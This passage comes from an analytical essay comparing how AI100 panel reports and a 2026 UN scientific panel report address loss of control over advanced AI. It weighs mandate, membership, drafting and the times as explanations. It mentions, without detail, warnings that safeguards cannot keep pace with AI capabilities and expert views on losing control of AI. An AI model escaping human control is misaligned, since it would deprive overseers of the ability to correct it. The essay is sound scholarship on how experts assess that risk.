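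On this account, the times best explain why the sentence on control appeared, and the mandate best explains its length. Drafting explains much of the contrast in tone. The changed mix of disciplines among the members explains some of the attention to bias but very little about control. AAAI's 2008–09 panel had considered and doubted I. J. Good's idea of an intelligence explosion, and this account does not require anyone to have found it more believable since.

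The mandate and the members are hard to separate because, according to AI100, the Standing Committee chooses both. Its decision to fund the two workshops shaped both the second panel's questions and its membership. If the committee had instead funded a workshop on controlling advanced AI, it would probably have written a question on that subject and recruited someone to answer it.

The same problem affects the newer international panels. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) came out in July 2026. The General Assembly set up the panel in 2025, and the UN Innovation Network describes its mandate as "strictly scientific" and non-political. It covers opportunities and impacts as well as risks. When it announced the report, the United Nations (2026) stressed the panel's warning that existing safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's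 growing capabilities. A fuller report is due in 2027.

Like the 2021 AI100 panel's sentence, that warning links the danger to growing capability. It is broader, though, since safeguards can fail against fraud or cyberattacks while people remain in control of the AI. It also came after five years of rapid progress, which supports the view that the times explain the difference. But Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Reports, also co-chairs the UN panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, according to a United Nations briefing on the report. He has warned publicly about losing control of AI since 2023. The two bodies therefore don't provide independent evidence, and a sceptic could say that governments received a worried report because they chose a chair who was already worried. The disagreements published in the Safety Reports weaken that objection, since they include the views of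 experts who think loss of control implausible.

A more basic limit is the lack of public drafts. Drafting would explain more of the difference if editors cut a longer discussion of advanced AI from early versions of the 2016 report, but the charge and the choice of members would explain more if the subject never came up until somebody wrote the executive summary. The published text fits both possibilities equally well.

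AI100's third report offers the best comparison so far, because the committee kept the standing questions. Most of the panel was new, but Constantin lists Walsh, who was also on the 2021 panel, among its members. Smith reproduces the report's takeaway that risks "once seen as pure science fiction" are emerging. The committee hadn't added a question about long-term risk, so that can't explain the takeaway. The new members could, but Walsh's presence and the events of the previous five years make the times a better explanation. The panel also put cybersecurity and military AI among its main points, which supports this explanation because both had changed greatly since 2021 and neither had a standing question of its own.
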